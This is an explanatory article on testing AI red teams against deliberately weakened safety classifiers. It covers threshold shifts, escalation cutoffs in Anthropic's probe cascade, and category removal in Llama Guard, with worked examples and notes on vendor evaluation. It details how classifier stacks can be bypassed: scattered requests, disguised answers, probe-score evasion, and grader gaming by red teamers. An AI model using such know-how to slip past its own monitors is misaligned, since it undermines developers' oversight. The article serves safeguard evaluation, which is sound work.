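# Deliberately weakened safety classifiers as test targets for AI red teams

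## What is being weakened, and why would a tester want that?

Companies that offer large language models to the public add safeguards against misuse. A model that can tutor a chemistry student could also help someone make a chemical weapon, and the developer wants to allow the first use and prevent the second. Developers rely heavily on classifiers, which are models that read text and score how likely it is to be harmful. If the score reaches a preset threshold, the system blocks the request or cuts off the answer. The classifiers, the main model's own refusals, and measures such as account bans together make up the safeguard stack.

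Developers also use red teams, which are groups of people or automated systems that try to get past the safeguards and report how they did it. Some red teamers are employees, some work for specialist firms, and some take part in bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for successful attacks. A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to answer a request it should have refused, and a universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works on most or all of the harmful requests in a domain. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because someone pursuing a harmful project needs many answers and would otherwise have to find a new jailbreak for each.

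Red teams usually test a developer's classifiers, but a deliberately weakened classifier lets the developer test the red team. The developer copies its defences, weakens the classifiers in the copy in a way it has documented beforehand, and gives the copy to a red team. The developer already knows where the weakness is, so if the red team finds it, the developer learns about the red team's ability but little about the classifiers.

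### One request through the stack

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical developer's safeguards, choosing ones they expect leading AI companies to use. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. Suppose a user asks this developer's AI system for help with a toxic agent.

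Before the user can type anything, a know-your-customer check ties the account to an identity, which makes it hard for a banned user to open another. An input classifier then scores the user's request before the main model responds. If the score is at or above the threshold, the system rejects the request and logs the incident. Otherwise the request reaches the main model, which may still refuse because its developer trained it to turn down requests of this kind. If the model answers, another classifier checks the answer. Strictly speaking, an output classifier reads only the answer, but the one that Clymer and colleagues describe also reads the request, which makes it an exchange classifier. The user sees the answer only if it passes this check.

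The developer also uses the logs for slower defences. Repeated suspicious requests lead to a suspension, then a warning and a ban, and in egregious cases a human reviews the record and reports the user to the authorities. The developer also buys jailbreaks from outsiders and retrains the model and the classifiers every 24 hours on whatever it has found. Under the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, classifiers are system safeguards because they stop a person who already has access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system. Identity checks are access safeguards, and the daily retraining is a maintenance safeguard.

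The layers back each other up, so weakening one classifier does not necessarily let a harmful request through the whole stack. If the input classifier lets the request pass, the model may still refuse it, or the exchange classifier may still catch the answer. The request succeeds only if every other layer also fails on it.

### Anthropic's cascade

In January 2026, Anthropic, the company behind Claude, published a detailed account of its own classifiers, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The paper begins with the design Anthropic wanted to replace, in which an input classifier read the request and an output classifier read only the answer. Attackers beat that pair in two ways. Some scattered fragments of a harmful request through innocent-looking material, so the input classifier found nothing wrong. Others got the model to answer in disguised language,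 which can look harmless without the request.

Anthropic addressed this with a single exchange classifier, which scores the request and then rechecks the growing answer alongside the request after each batch of tokens (words or pieces of words). Red teamers found serious vulnerabilities in this system less often, but it took about 50% more compute to run.

A cascade reduces the compute needed for classification. A classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that uses more. The first stage can tolerate many false alarms because flagging an exchange sends it for a second check rather than triggering a refusal. In Anthropic's first cascade, a small language model screened the traffic and passed about 10% of it to a larger one.

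The production version screens with something far cheaper, a linear probe. While a language model writes, it computes long lists of internal numbers, its activations, at every token. The probe reuses those numbers. At token *t* it computes

p = σ(W·ψₜ + b)

where ψₜ is the list of activations, W and b are weights that the probe has learned from labelled examples, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result is an estimate of the probability that the exchange is harmful. A running average over recent tokens smooths the scores, so that one stray spike does not flag a harmless answer. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the saving with Google's open Gemma models: a probe on the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier of 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

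When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a separate classifier that Anthropic built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. The system bases its final decision on a combination of the two raw scores, weighted 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. Anthropic ran this system in the background on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05%, or about five in every 10,000 exchanges.

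Those figures show how many of the exchanges flagged by the first stage are cleared by the second. They also show that a cascade fails differently from the older pair of classifiers. In the older design, the input and output classifiers can each block an exchange on their own, so one can catch what the other misses. In the cascade, the better classifier runs only on exchanges that the probe flags, and its low score can then bring the combined score back below the blocking threshold. Damage to either stage can therefore let through exchanges that the other stage does not block. This follows from the design, though Anthropic's paper does not discuss deliberate weakening. A tester who wants to introduce a weakness would have to decide which stage to put it in.

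### What counts as a weakened target

A weakened target is a copy of a safeguard stack in which every layer still runs, but the classifiers have deliberately been made worse for testing. The tester keeps an unmodified copy, called the reference stack, for comparison. A planted hole is a weakness that the tester put in and recorded in advance. An unplanted hole is any other weakness that lets the red team through, and the deployed product may well share it.

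A tester can weaken a classifier by raising its threshold, so that it lets more doubtful material pass. The tester can also remove something from the classifier's coverage, such as one category of harm or one kind of input. A narrower option is to open one specific gap and leave the classifier as strict as before everywhere else.

Safeguard researchers already work with other stripped-down systems that are easy to confuse with a weakened classifier. The best known is the helpful-only model, which its developer has trained to answer every request. Clymer and colleagues call it the pre-mitigation assistant and compare other answers to its answers. An answer that a red teamer extracts from the guarded system scores 1 if it is as helpful as the pre-mitigation answer and 0 if it is no help at all. A helpful-only model involves a change to the model, not to the classifiers. A tester could put intact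 classifiers around it, and the red team would have an easier time because the model would no longer refuse. But any classifier holes the team found would be existing ones that nobody had recorded, so the tester would have no list of known holes to check the team's findings against.

Switching off a whole layer of safeguards is also different from planting a hole in a working classifier. Clymer and colleagues propose switching off account bans during their main evaluation, because red teamers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks and the results get noisier. Instead, the system tells the red teamer when a ban would have occurred and adds a time penalty. A separate team works out how large the penalty should be by trying to get around the identity checks. This setup is meant to measure the safeguards. Removing the entire output check, for instance, would reveal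 little about how well a red team can search, because whatever the model writes would go straight back to the user. When a working classifier has a planted hole, the red team has to search for what gets through.

Both operations have precedents in older research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model misreads them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) advises researchers to remove all the defence components and attack what remains, which corresponds to switching off a layer. If the model still looks robust, something other than the defence is probably making the attack fail. The paper also advises setting any tunable constant in the defence to a bad value and showing that the model becomes vulnerable, which corresponds closely to raising a threshold.

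### The trouble with an empty report

If a red team works for three weeks and reports no way through the stack, the stack may be strong, or the team may have searched badly because it lacked skill or time, lost interest, or had its own reasons not to try hard. Its report would look the same in every case.

The wrong equipment can produce the same result. *AI red teaming design threat models and tools*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of a bank that hires people to test its security. Lockpicks help a team testing the doors, but they look suspicious on a team trying to talk its way past the staff. If the bank hands out the wrong tools, it can end up with a false sense of security even if the team made an honest effort.

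Cunningham and colleagues describe a real case in a footnote. It concerns the two-stage cascade before Anthropic added the probe. Bounty participants sent that system about 569,000 queries, trying to get detailed answers to eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They found five high-risk vulnerabilities, which were attacks that, on more than five of the eight questions, drew out at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. No attack did this on all eight, which Cunningham and colleagues present as the crucial result. In the footnote, they add that expert red teamers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

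So a developer who relied only on the bounty's result would have been too confident, because half a million queries had not exposed the weakness.

The footnote omits the number of experts, the hours they worked, the tools they used and how many of the eight questions their attacks answered. The meaning of "universal" also varies. Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works consistently on a majority of the target questions, and some of the bounty's own five finds might meet that definition, but their headline result uses the stricter standard of all eight. The experts may have been more skilled than the bounty participants, or they may have had better software and more patience. The footnote does establish that the outcome depended on who was looking for jailbreaks and how. For the later production system, Cunningham and colleagues again report no attack that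 answered all eight questions, after an estimated 1,736 hours of work, but they do not mention in those results whether comparable outside experts had tried.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much an empty report is worth. The paper is a preprint by a single author at a security company's research lab, and its mathematics is, by her own account, elementary, but it isolates what is missing. Take two hypotheses about a system: its risk is elevated, or its risk is acceptable. Let q₁ be the probability that a red-team campaign produces a harmful result if the risk is elevated, and q₀ the probability that it does so if the risk is acceptable. After *n* independent campaigns that all come back empty, the odds that the risk is elevated change by the factor

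Λ₀ = [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ

A factor of 1 means that the empty reports carry no information. The smaller the factor, the more reassuring they are.

Here "elevated risk" can stand for a stack with a serious hole in it. Suppose the developer initially thinks a serious hole is as likely as not, and one campaign finds nothing. The pairs of rates in the first two rows are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements. The third row and the last column are calculated with the same formula.

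| q₁ (hole present) | q₀ (no serious hole) | Factor | Probability of a serious hole after an empty report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 10% |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 40% |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 47% |

The red team in the bottom row finds one serious hole in five. When it reports nothing, the developer's estimate of the chance that a serious hole exists falls only from 50% to 47%, which hardly justifies the fee. The red team in the middle row raises the alarm about nearly everything, which shows why a high success rate alone proves little.

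Kaur also insists on counting each whole campaign as one trial, so an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each shaped by the reply to the last, has run a single trial. By that rule, the 569,000 queries in Anthropic's bounty amount to far fewer independent trials.

To estimate q₁, the evaluator needs a positive control, which in laboratory science is a sample that should test positive. If it tests negative, something is wrong with the test. Kaur's version is a reference model that evaluators know has the dangerous capability. She writes that laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none report how often their procedure succeeds on them. Without that rate, she argues, nobody can judge how much it means when the procedure finds nothing.

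A weakened target would do the same job for a safeguard stack. This is an inference from her argument about models, since she does not discuss weakened classifiers. A campaign against planted holes measures how often the red team finds holes of that kind, but q₁ in the formula concerns the holes in the real stack, which may be of other kinds.

### How buyers judge red teams now

The question matters commercially because developers rely on outsiders. The AI Security Institute recommends that third parties, such as bounty platforms and red-teaming organisations, either gather the evidence on a developer's safeguards or assess it, so somebody has to choose the third party.

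OWASP, a non-profit best known for its guides to web security, addressed that choice on 4 February 2026 with *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0*. The guide lists green flags and red flags for both consulting firms and automated tools. According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, good vendors run multi-turn attacks that the client can reproduce, design custom tests that turn up novel findings, and have a human verify anything serious. Bad vendors pass off stock libraries of known jailbreaks as original work, or promise one-click testing and complete coverage. OWASP also wants buyers to demand transparent metrics, including the jailbreak success rate and the rate at which attacks bypass the guardrails.

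The German penetration-testing firm usd (2026), in *OWASP “Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0”*, calls the guide solid but criticises it for overemphasising automated tools and for dividing AI systems too crudely into simple and advanced. The firm sells expert manual testing, so its preference for human testers is unsurprising. It also confirms that the guide provides checklists and questionnaires for buyers and calls for clear logs and success rates from vendors.

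This advice is sensible and would help a buyer screen out many poor vendors, but nearly all of it concerns what a vendor finds and how well the vendor documents it. A bypass rate depends on both the attacker and the defence, so a vendor whose clients have weak defences will look impressive. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a 2026 paper on attack success rates, examines when such a rate can count as a measure of a system's safety or an attack's power. None of the OWASP metrics that Help Net Security lists counts the vulnerabilities a vendor missed, and nobody could compute that number without knowing how many there were in total.

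The public description of OWASP's guide does not mention asking vendors to prove themselves on a target with known flaws, and neither do the accounts by Help Net Security and usd. The detailed checklists could still include such a requirement, but it would be odd for two reviewers writing for buyers to leave out something so concrete.

Clymer and colleagues say more about how to motivate a red team. The developer they describe recruits contractors and, through a bounty, members of the public. It chooses contractors for their technical skill and credentials in evading safeguards, and pays them a flat wage plus a bonus for maximising the risk the evaluation measures. Bounty participants earn money only for requests they get answered. Contractors should have no equity in the developer or other large stake in the launch, since a red teamer who profits from the launch has a reason to find nothing.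 To guard against boredom, the developer drops contractors who do much worse than the rest.

Dropping the weakest performers comes closest to measuring skill, but only relative to the other contractors in the pool. If all of them overlook the same kind of hole, the ranking does not change and nobody loses a contract. This matters for the safety case that Clymer and colleagues build on the results, because one of its premises is that the red teamers are on average more competent than the novices the safeguards are supposed to stop (people with little experience in the field and less than $30,000 to spend). A score on planted holes would be more direct evidence of competence than credentials are, at least for the kinds of holes the tester thought to plant.

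### No vendor programme, and one close precedent

As of October 2026, no published programme appears to grade red-team vendors on deliberately weakened safety classifiers. Companies may well run such trials privately when deciding which firm to hire, and have no reason to publish the results. SecureIQLab (2026) has a related test plan for AI security with AMTSO, an industry body for security testing standards. The plan's headings cover input security, output security, false positives and a scorecard, but it appears to grade protective products rather than the people who attack them.

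The idea is older than language-model safeguards. Software engineers have long planted bugs to see how many their testers catch, which is called error seeding. In machine learning, Carlini and colleagues recommend that people who invent a new attack first confirm that it works on models built to be insecure, because it is easy to design an attack that never succeeds.

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, turned that advice into a formal test for attacks on image classifiers. Researchers who propose a defence normally attack it themselves and report that the attack failed, which leaves the same doubt as an empty red-team report. The test keeps all of the defended classifier except the last layer, which turns internal features into a label. The tester samples slightly altered copies of an image, some well inside the limit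 on how far an attacker may alter it and some exactly on that limit. The tester then trains a new last layer to give the two groups different labels, and skips the image if the new layer cannot separate them perfectly. This guarantees that every copy on the limit is a successful attack. The researchers' own attack should find one, and if it doesn't, its failure against the real defence is little evidence that the defence works.

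Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the evaluations of thirteen published defences, with a pass mark of a 95% success rate, and eleven evaluations failed. In one case the original attack found a planted weakness only 4% of the time, because a mistake in the evaluation code let some of the model's internal settings drift during the attack. With the mistake corrected and a longer search, the attack found the planted weakness every time. When used against the real defence, the corrected attack reduced the share of images classified correctly from the roughly 60% its creators had reported to 1% or less.

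This is the most encouraging result available for anyone who wants to test red teams this way, because missing a planted weakness showed that the search was bad, and the repaired search then found a real weakness. A pass was weaker evidence, since two flawed evaluations also passed. One used a sound attack but aimed it at the wrong label, and in the other the planted weakness was so easy that random guessing found it more than three-quarters of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore treat a pass as necessary but not sufficient for a trustworthy evaluation. They were also testing software, which can rerun the same attack on each image without carrying anything over from the last one. A human red team learns as it goes and may guess that somebody has rigged the target. It also works in language, where a tester has no comparable way to guarantee by construction that a planted weakness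 can be reached.

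## What happens when a classifier's threshold is moved?

The quickest way to weaken a classifier is to change the score at which it blocks, leaving the model unchanged. The tester edits one number and can restore it afterwards.

When a high score means danger, a tester weakens the classifier by raising the cutoff, so that it blocks less. People often mistakenly call this "lowering the threshold" because they also use "threshold" to mean how strict a filter is. In Microsoft's training exercise *Apply content filters to prevent the output of harmful content*, students "raise the blocking threshold" for hate content to make the filter stricter. A tester can avoid misunderstandings by recording the cutoff as a number, along with the flag rate on a fixed set of conversations before and after the change. If the flag rate has fallen, the classifier has become more lenient.

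### How developers choose a cutoff

A classifier's scores don't determine where the cutoff should go, so a developer has to decide how many false alarms its users will tolerate. For most of their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues set each threshold so that the classifier would refuse the highest-scoring 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations between people and ChatGPT. They count those refusals as false alarms, which is reasonable because hardly anyone in an ordinary set of conversations is trying to make a weapon.

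Fixing the rate of false alarms makes classifiers comparable, since any classifier can stop nearly every attack if it also refuses a large share of ordinary requests. Anthropic's early prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the company's original pair of input and output classifiers. The prototype's developers had prioritized robustness in both the design and the thresholds.

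For a later version, the developers tried many combinations of input and output thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks while the whole system stayed within set limits on false alarms. On WildChat conversations with several turns, the classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate. The resulting system added 0.38 points on production traffic. Better thresholds explain only part of the improvement, because the developers had also expanded the list of permitted topics and the training data, and had narrowed the system to chemical weapons. Because they tuned the two thresholds as a pair, neither has a correct value on its own, and a tester who moves one changes the trade-off between catching jailbreaks and raising false alarms that the developers chose for the whole system.

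A classifier's flag rate at a fixed threshold depends on the conversations it is tested on. Cunningham and colleagues set both their older two-classifier system and their exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but on production traffic the older system refused 0.073% and the exchange classifier 0.038%. A tester who measures the reference stack on one set of conversations and the weakened target on another could therefore mistake a difference between the conversations for a difference between the classifiers.

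### A worked example

Suppose the scores of ordinary exchanges follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of harmful exchanges follow the same curve with a mean of 4.5. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, then a cutoff at c gives

flag rate on ordinary exchanges = 1 − Φ(c)

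miss rate on harmful exchanges = Φ(c − 4.5)

| Cutoff | Ordinary exchanges flagged | Harmful exchanges missed |
|---|---|---|
| 3.09 | 1 in 1,000 | 8% |
| 3.5 | 1 in 4,300 | 16% |
| 4.0 | 1 in 32,000 | 31% |
| 4.5 | 1 in 294,000 | 50% |

The top row shows the reference classifier, which has a 0.1% flag rate. Raising the cutoff to 4.5 lets through half of all harmful exchanges, up from about one in twelve. The change affects only about one ordinary exchange in a thousand, so ordinary users would hardly notice.

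How much a move weakens the classifier also depends on where the threshold starts. The first step in the table, from 3.09 to 3.5, is the smallest but still doubles the miss rate. A step of the same size would barely change the miss rate of a classifier whose threshold was far below nearly all the harmful scores. Testers therefore have to measure the miss rate on harmful examples, because the size of the move alone doesn't determine how weak the target has become.

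If a classifier checks the answer while the main model is writing it, a higher cutoff also means that some harmful answers are blocked later, after the user has seen more text. The table doesn't show this delay, but even a short one can matter. During the red teaming that Sharma and colleagues describe, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The cause was a software error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer. When a tester raises the cutoff of such a classifier, it makes sense to record how much text users receive before each block, as well as how many harmful answers are never blocked.

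### Two layers and shared mistakes

Two such classifiers can be used together, one reading the request and the other reading the answer, with either able to block the exchange. With both cutoffs at 3.09, each classifier misses about 7.9% of harmful exchanges. If a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, the share that passes both is 0.079 × 0.079, or about 0.6%. Raising one cutoff to 4.5, where a classifier misses half of harmful exchanges, increases that share to 0.079 × 0.5, or about 4%. Raising both increases it to 25%.

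Assuming that the two classifiers fail independently is optimistic, because a request in an obscure code may confuse both, especially if they learned from similar examples. The next table repeats the calculation for different correlations between the two classifiers' scores for harmful exchanges. In this calculation, a correlation of 0 means that the scores are independent, and a correlation of 1 means that they are always the same.

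| Correlation | Neither layer weakened | One layer weakened | Both weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 4% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 6.8% | 33% |
| 1 | 8% | 8% | 50% |

When the layers' errors are correlated, more attacks get through the intact stack than if the errors were independent, almost four times as many in the middle row. Correlation also makes it harder to weaken the stack by changing one layer. If the errors are independent, raising one threshold multiplies the number of successful attacks by six. At a correlation of 0.5 it multiplies them by three, and at a correlation of 1 it changes nothing, because the other layer still blocks everything it blocked before. A tester who raises only one threshold could end up with a target that is hardly weaker than the reference stack, and then mistake the lack of successful attacks for a failure by the red team.

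Cunningham and colleagues measured how correlated three of their classifiers were on roughly 7,000 exchanges from red teamers whose work was not in the training data. Two were separate language models, one about a third the size of the other, and the third was the linear probe, which reads the main model's internal activations. The probe's ranking of the exchanges was less similar to the larger language model's than the two language models' rankings were to each other. Combining the probe with the larger language model also stopped more attacks than combining the two language models. All three were trained on the same kind of data, so the probe's mistakes seem to have differed more because it reads a different signal. The result shows only that one pair was less correlated than another, not that the pair was independent.

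Sharma and colleagues ran a random 10% of the prompts from their red-teaming programme against different versions of their system. About 14% succeeded against a model with safety training but no classifiers. Adding an input classifier reduced that to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. The input classifier therefore stopped about six in seven of the attacks that would have worked, and the output classifier stopped three-quarters of the remainder. The comparison does not include the output classifier alone, so the figures don't show whether it did worse than usual on attacks that had already got past the input classifier. A tester planning to weaken one layer could find out by running the same attacks against each layer separately and then against both.

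### When the attacker adapts

A miss rate is an average over a fixed set of exchanges, but a red team writes new ones and can keep trying. If each attempt is a new random draw from the harmful scores in the worked example and the layers err independently, an attacker would need about 159 attempts on average to get through the reference stack, 25 with one layer weakened and four with both weakened. A persistent attacker would eventually get through all three, so raising the thresholds mostly saves the red team time.

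Real attackers also learn from each refusal. Suppose one of them finds a disguise that lowers the score of every harmful exchange by 1.41 points. This has the same effect on the miss rate as raising the threshold from 3.09 to 4.5. If the disguise works equally well on both layers, 25% of the attacker's exchanges get through the unmodified stack. In this simple model, raising the threshold gives every attacker the advantage that a skilled one could have gained by finding a better disguise. Success against such a target may therefore be evidence of the red team's persistence but not of its ability to find the disguise itself.

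The model's predictions can be far from a real classifier's results, as the prototype that refused 44% of traffic shows. In the worked example, a flag rate of 44% would correspond to a cutoff of about 0.15, and the classifier would miss only about seven harmful exchanges in a million. Yet Sharma and colleagues received 113 jailbreak reports for the prototype, and nine of them described jailbreaks that got answers to more than six of the ten target questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

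Those successes should be discounted somewhat because, according to Sharma and colleagues, the most successful participants mainly exploited the automated grading. Some reworded a harmful question until it was nearly innocent, and others drew out very long answers that gained points through length. The researchers conclude that attackers target the weakest component, which in this case was the evaluation rather than the classifiers. A red team testing a weakened classifier may likewise find it easier to beat the grader than to find the weakness. The episode still supports the general point that attackers move away from the examples the developer used to measure the miss rate. Sharma and colleagues also caution that their improved classifiers' even better results on the old attacks may not be representative, because the red teamers had never targeted those classifiers.

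Disguising an attack can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks that scatter the request and disguise the answer, and measured Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. A more lenient threshold should allow a lighter disguise, so the red team might get better answers as well as more of them. The researchers did not test this, but a tester could check by grading the detail of the answers from both stacks instead of only counting those that got through.

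### Moving the cutoff inside a cascade

The two-layer calculation is based on both classifiers processing every exchange. In Anthropic's cascade, the larger classifier processes only the exchanges that the probe escalates. The system has one cutoff for escalating an exchange and another for blocking it, and moving each one does a different kind of damage.

An example with invented cutoffs makes this clearer, since the paper does not give the real ones. Suppose the probe escalates any exchange with a raw score of 1 or more, and the system blocks if the combined score is 2 or more. An exchange gets 1.5 from the probe and 4 from the classifier, so with Anthropic's weights its combined score is

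0.55 × 1.5 + 0.45 × 4 = 2.6

and the system blocks it. If the tester raises the blocking cutoff to 3, the classifier still reads the exchange and gives it a 4, but the system lets it through. If the tester raises the escalation cutoff to 2 instead, the exchange never reaches the classifier. Its score of 4 would have been enough to block the exchange, but the system never computes it. Anyone who tested the classifier separately would find it in perfect order.

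Only exchanges that the probe escalates reach the second classifier, so raising the escalation cutoff raises the lowest miss rate the whole system can achieve. With the bell curves from the worked example, the production probe's escalation rate of 5.5% corresponds to a cutoff of about 1.6, and only 0.2% of harmful exchanges would never reach the second classifier. If the tester raised the cutoff until the probe escalated just 0.1% of ordinary traffic, that share would rise to 8%. At a cutoff of 4.5 it would be half, and even a perfect second classifier could not bring the miss rate below 50%.

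For their earlier cascade, Cunningham and colleagues deliberately set the escalation cutoff low enough to flag the vast majority of examples from internal red teaming. They set the second classifier so that it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat on its own. A tester who raises the escalation cutoff undoes the broad first-stage screening.

Moving the threshold may barely change the refusal rate. In Anthropic's trial on live traffic, the system would have refused fewer than one in a hundred of the exchanges it escalated. If the refused exchanges mostly had high probe scores, the tester could cut escalation sharply with little change in refusals on ordinary traffic. The tester should also log the share of traffic that the probe escalates, which would show the change more clearly.

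In this design, an attack that lowers the probe's score makes escalation less likely and also lowers the combined total if the exchange is escalated anyway. Because of the weights, the second classifier has to score an exchange about 1.2 points higher to offset each point the probe has lost. A red team that learned to fool the probe could therefore benefit at both stages, even if the tester had moved only one cutoff.

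Some evidence suggests that raising the escalation cutoff does not always reduce robustness much. Cunningham and colleagues varied the cutoff to trade compute against robustness. On recorded jailbreaks, a cascade of the probe and the separate classifier stopped more attacks than the classifier alone, with about a hundredth of the compute. The tester may therefore have to raise the cutoff a long way before the target becomes noticeably weaker. But recorded attacks are not adapted to the new cutoff, and a live red team might learn to keep the probe's score low.

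### The settings that commercial filters offer

Testers can sometimes move a threshold without access to the classifier's internals, because several companies let customers adjust the filters around their hosted models. Google's *Safety settings*, the guide to filters in the Gemini API, lists four settings for each category, and AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists four levels of filter strength. Microsoft offers severity thresholds in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. OpenAI provides moderation scores and leaves the cutoff to the developer.

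| Filter | Settings, from strictest to most lenient | What the score expresses |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini API | Block most, Block some, Block few, Off | Probability of harm |
| AWS, Bedrock Guardrails | High, Medium, Low, None | Confidence that content is harmful |
| Microsoft, Foundry | Low, Medium, High, Off | Severity of harm |
| OpenAI, moderation models | No presets; scores from 0 to 1 | Confidence that content falls in a category |

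AWS and Microsoft use the same threshold names in opposite ways. AWS names its levels after the strength of the filter, so High is the strictest setting. Microsoft names them after the severity of the content that triggers the filter. In Foundry, a threshold of Low flags content of low severity and everything worse, while High flags only the worst and is the most lenient setting that still blocks anything. Yet the Microsoft table that describes this behaviour also labels Low "least restrictive" and High "most restrictive", which is the reverse. A tester who relied on those labels to weaken the target would make it stricter instead. Microsoft's documentation for the AI features built into Windows describes "low" as the stricter setting, which matches how Foundry behaves.

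Google leaves its adjustable filters off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, on the grounds that the models are safe enough for most uses. Even the "Block few" setting is therefore stricter than the default. To compare a weakened filter with the original, a tester would have to choose a strict setting for the reference stack and then relax it in the copy. Google keeps some protections on for everyone, including those against content that endangers children. Microsoft lets only approved customers switch its adjustable filters off.

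The same setting can mean different things even within one company. The Gemini API blocks content based on the probability that it is harmful, not on how severe the harm would be. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes a filter that gives each response a probability score and a severity score, both from 0 to 1, and sorts each score into four levels. By default, the Google Cloud version of the API blocks a response if either score reaches the chosen level, whereas the web console's settings use probability alone. The tester should record both the product that supplied the filter and the active setting.

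According to AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters*, customers can set different filter levels for prompts and responses, so they can weaken one layer alone. A tester could leave the input filter on High and relax the output filter to Low, or do the reverse, and see whether the red team notices which side has become easier to get past.

These presets are coarse, so a tester who wants a miss rate of exactly 30% is unlikely to find one that gives it. OpenAI's scores allow finer control because the developer can block at any number. However, OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind the scores and warns that custom cutoffs may need recalibration. In a longer trial, a cutoff that made a target moderately weak in the first week might have a different effect after an upgrade. Google Cloud does not update the configurable filter for a model version it has already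 released, so a trial there has a steadier target.

### What a red team can report

When a tester raises a threshold, every exchange that scores between the old cutoff and the new one gets through. In the worked example, that is 42% of harmful exchanges. These exchanges may have nothing in common except their scores, which the red team normally cannot see. Even two phrasings of the same request may fall on opposite sides of the cutoff. The team finds that more of its attacks work, across many subjects, but it has no specific gap to describe. Removing a harm category, by contrast, creates a weakness tied to a particular subject.

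Severity filters are a partial exception. Microsoft describes each severity band in detail, so moving a threshold from Medium to High lets through a known kind of material. In the violence category, for example, the medium band includes bullying and graphic descriptions of death. Microsoft sets the default for text models at Medium, so a one-step change is enough to admit this material. A red team could work out that the filter stops extremist propaganda but lets threats through, and report that as a finding.

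With probability filters, the extra successes would probably still cluster on certain questions, because some are easier than others. In the bounty that Sharma and colleagues ran, more than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest of the ten target questions and only four on the hardest. If raising the threshold let through attacks on the easy questions first, the red team might wrongly attribute them to a weakness in one topic when the tester had weakened the classifier on every topic.

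To recognise a general rise in the success rate, the team also needs to know what rate to expect, and modest differences are hard to detect. Cunningham and colleagues report 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to their older system and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, so the older system's rate was about twice as high. If the exchange classifier had been as weak as the older system, its testers would still have found two or fewer vulnerabilities about one time in five, according to a simple calculation that treats queries as independent. A threshold change that doubles the number of vulnerabilities could therefore easily go unnoticed in a campaign of that size.

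A bigger change to the threshold is easier to notice, particularly if the same team attacks both the weakened target and the reference stack without knowing which is which. The team could then report how long each took to break and how often its attacks worked, and the tester could ask it which stack was weaker. This would fairly test whether a red team can measure a defence, but not whether it can locate a particular weakness, because moving a threshold does not create one.

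## How is a category or a kind of input taken out of coverage?

A tester can create a weakness in a known place by removing a category or a kind of input from the classifier's coverage. Some classifiers read a written policy every time they run, and the tester can delete a category from that policy. Others learn their categories in training, so the tester has to retrain them without examples of the category. The tester can also add a rule that lets certain inputs skip the classifier, without changing the classifier itself.

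Suppose a company forbids its chatbot from giving advice on making cheese, and enforces this with an input classifier and an output classifier. Its policy has separate categories for fresh cheese, hard cheese, soft-ripened cheese such as brie, and blue cheese, plus a catch-all for other home dairy projects. The tester wants a copy of this system that allows advice on blue cheese but still blocks the rest.

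To remove blue cheese from a classifier's coverage, the tester first has to decide which questions count as being about blue cheese. Questions about Stilton and Roquefort clearly do. Questions about a brie with blue veins, or about growing the mould without making any cheese, could go either way. If the tester leaves such cases undecided and a red team gets an answer to one, nobody can say afterwards whether the team found the planted hole or one the tester didn't plant.

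### Deleting a category from the written policy

Meta's Llama Guard was an early classifier that read its policy at run time. On each call, it receives the conversation, a numbered list of categories with descriptions of what is safe and unsafe, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the chatbot's, and the required format for the verdict (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023, *Llama Guard*). It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the numbers of the violated categories. To leave out blue cheese, the tester deletes its entry from the list.

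Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard to stop flagging categories deleted in this way. In some training examples they removed categories that the conversation did not violate and kept the label. In others they removed all the violated categories and changed the label to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers so that the classifier could not memorise them.

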